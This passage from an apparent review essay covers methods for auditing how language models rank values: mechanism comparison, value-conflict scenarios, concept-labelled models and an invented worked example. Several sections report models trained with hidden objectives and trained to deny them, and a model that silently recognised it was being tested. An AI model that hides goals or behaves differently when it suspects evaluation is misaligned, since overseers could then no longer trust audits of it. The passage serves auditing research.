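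Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but assumes that the network encodes its features linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some features are encoded nonlinearly. They also found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as a model trained, so the map's complexity carries some information. An auditor could fix the type of map in advance and repeat the analysis on an untrained network. If the untrained network also appears to put honesty before kindness, the ranking comes from the map.

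Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether two models work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test this without first working out how either model works. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, so that every variant should follow the same procedure as its original. They then check whether one variant's representations are at least as close to those of another variant of the same model as to those of the other model, and repeat the comparison starting from the other model. If the two models follow the same procedure, the answer should be yes about half the time, or once per round of two comparisons. If they follow different procedures, both answers should usually be yes. With *s* yes answers in *n* rounds, the score is

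congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

which is 1 for an average of one yes per round and 0 for an average of two.

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 small networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of identifying who receives something, average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families.

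The test has two drawbacks for values. It requires knowing which components a model uses for the task, and researchers don't yet know this for complex value judgements. It also compares hidden representations, so it could not tell apart the plain and swapped networks described in the section on linear networks, because their hidden layers are identical even though they choose opposite replies.

### Choices when values conflict

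Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue for observing choices in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. A priority between values is an ordering, so an observer can see it only when the values compete. Observing choices also requires the least access to a model, so outside auditors can inspect companies' private models this way.

ConflictScope automates such tests. The auditor supplies a list of values, and the tool generates scenarios in which two of them conflict, collects a model's responses and ranks the values by which ones the responses support. The Bradley–Terry formula, used in reward modelling, can turn pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each value a strength, and the odds that a model chooses one value over another are the ratio of their strengths. If a model chooses honesty over kindness 75 percent of the time (odds of 3 to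 1) and kindness over autonomy 60 percent of the time (1.5 to 1), the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that the model will choose honesty over autonomy 82 percent of the time (4.5 to 1).

The auditor can check this prediction. If the model chooses honesty over autonomy only 40 percent of the time, the results form a circle, and no single ranking fits them. The model's priorities may be inconsistent, but the scenarios could also be responsible. For example, the conflicts between honesty and kindness might involve serious lies, while those between honesty and autonomy involve trivial ones. A different set of scenarios can produce a different ranking for the same model.

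Zhang and colleagues found that ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prioritized values differently in scenarios where values conflict than on a standard values questionnaire. They wrote 36 scenario templates for 12 pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's theory and expanded them into 1,440 questions. GPT-4o filled in the details and scored how well each response fitted a value, on a scale from 1 to 6. From the questionnaire to the scenarios, benevolence and tradition rose relative to the other values in all ten models. Conformity fell in nine, and its average change was −0.99 points. GPT-4o's scores agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but each pair of values had only three templates.

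Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to argue for one side of a conflict, argue for the other, or respond without an assigned role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the role favoured it and lowest when the role opposed it. They interpret this as evidence that a model's expressed priorities are easy to redirect. A debater can argue an assigned position without changing their own priorities, so the result is weak evidence about what a model does by default, but it does mean an auditor should test a system with the standing instructions it will have in use. Deadlines and forced choices also moved the models towards security and achieving goals and away from pleasure.

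To reduce dependence on scenarios, auditors could draw conflicts from real conversations, vary how much is at stake for each value, and report the spread of results as well as the average. However, a model might behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions suggested that it recognised the test in 16 percent of cases, although its output never mentioned this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1 percent.

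### Retraining and a fixed list of concepts

Developers often replace their models, and an audit of one model doesn't cover its successor. Even models trained the same way can weigh features very differently, as the 100 BERT models did, and a successor usually has new data and a new design. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares the problem to sampling. Researchers study particular models but want to draw conclusions about a larger population, and they lack clear principles for deciding which findings generalize.

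Some mechanisms recur across independently trained networks. Trott examined Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine seeds, and looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads appeared in every size after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing. An auditor might therefore expect a successor model to have a similar mechanism without knowing where to find it. The auditor would also need to recalculate any value direction or threshold calculated for the old model.

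Training a large model several times just to audit it would be very expensive. A developer could repeat only the final stages with different seeds, but this would probably understate the variation because all the copies would inherit the same base model.

Madsen and colleagues propose fixing the list of concepts before training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns from text labelled with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, and its design makes the score of each possible next token *y* an exact sum:

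score of *y* = φ₁(*y*) + φ₂(*y*) + … + ρ(*y*)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the remainder that no concept explains. Suppose that in one training run honesty contributes 2 to a frank answer and kindness contributes −1, while in the next run they contribute 1 and −2. An auditor could read off both pairs without finding and matching directions in each model. Madsen and colleagues present this as a remedy for the Rashomon problem, because every run uses the same list of concepts even though its parameters can differ.

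The fixed list would make a change in weighting easier to see, but it would not prevent one. A label can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Two training runs could similarly learn different versions of "honesty" under the same label. Much of the model's decision could also pass through the remainder ρ, so the auditor needs to know how large ρ is. The contributions also concern the next token, whereas a value judgement usually concerns a whole reply.

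The design seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Developers would have to adopt the design before training, so it can't help with existing models.

### An illustrative audit

The following example uses invented numbers. Two models, A and B, advise writers on their manuscripts. When either model chooses between two replies, the natural logarithm of the odds that it chooses the first is

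*w*ₕ × (difference in honesty) + *w*ₖ × (difference in kindness)

where each difference is in steps on a rating scale, and *w*ₕ and *w*ₖ are the model's reliance on honesty and kindness. The auditor doesn't know these two numbers at the start.

| Invented measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for honesty | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of a probe for kindness | 94% | 94% |
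| Crosscoder's *R* for both features | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chooses a reply one step more honest and one step kinder | 92% | 92% |
| Reliance on honesty, from editing activations | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Reliance on kindness, from editing activations | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of honesty to kindness | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chooses a reply one step more honest but one step less kind | 77% | 31% |

The first four rows show no difference between the models. Both encode both features, and on ordinary pairs, where the better reply is both more honest and kinder, the two reliances add up to 2.4 in each model. Even if conflicts made up 1 percent of an ordinary test, the models' overall rates of choosing the more honest reply would differ by less than half a percentage point.

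Editing the activations separates the models because it changes honesty while kindness stays fixed, in effect creating artificial conflicts inside the network. The auditor can also use the edits to predict the models' choices in real conflicts. Model A's log-odds of choosing the frank reply should be 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, a probability of 77 percent, and model B's should be 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, or 31 percent. The last row matches these predictions. If it did not, the auditor should trust the choices and conclude that the edits had failed to capture how the models use honesty and kindness.

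The reliance figures can also explain why different scenarios give different rankings. In the last row, the flattering reply is one step less honest than the frank one, and model B usually prefers it. If the flattering reply is two steps less honest, model B chooses each reply half the time, and if it is three steps less honest, model B chooses the frank reply 69 percent of the time. An auditor would therefore report that B puts kindness first after testing only small lies, but honesty first after testing only large ones. Both results follow from the ratio of 0.5, which means that B gives one step of kindness the same weight as two steps of honesty.

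Suppose the developer then trains each model four more times. If the new versions of A choose the frank reply in 64 to 80 percent of the one-step conflicts and the new versions of B in 24 to 45 percent, the difference probably comes from how the developer trained them. If the new versions of A instead range from 30 to 80 percent, the auditor can describe the version of A they inspected but can't say much about the next one.

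### How well auditors do now

Real measurements are much less dependable than those in the example. Researchers test auditing tools by training models to have a hidden behaviour or objective and asking auditors to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained it further not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

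With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without internal access. Tools that read or edit activations helped somewhat on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but did little for models that had learned from example conversations.

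Steering towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent. The researchers calculated this direction by contrasting honest responses with dishonest ones, much as others compute value directions, so auditors have reason to be cautious about relying on such directions. The agent may be partly responsible for the result, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored useful evidence from its tools, failed to separate it from noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A stronger auditor might do better with the same tools.

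Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Without access to the data that had taught the model this motivation, AI auditors found it 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time with other internal tools. Access to training data makes a large difference. When four human teams took part in an earlier version of this test, the three with access to the data found the hidden objective.

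The tool's descriptions can also be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that they sometimes include made-up details about the text the model has read, though the general theme is usually right. The researchers also tested whether a description could be used to change a decision. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the change into a direction and steered the model with it. This worked about half the time.

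Some leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious about full explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning is a less complete record for auditors. Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

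These exercises also test a different skill from the one the example requires. Ordinary models lack the implanted behaviour, so an auditor can succeed by noticing it. An auditor of values often has to compare how much weight a model gives to two considerations that every model recognises. A suitable exercise would train pairs of models to detect honesty and kindness equally well but trade them off at different known rates, then ask auditors to estimate those rates.
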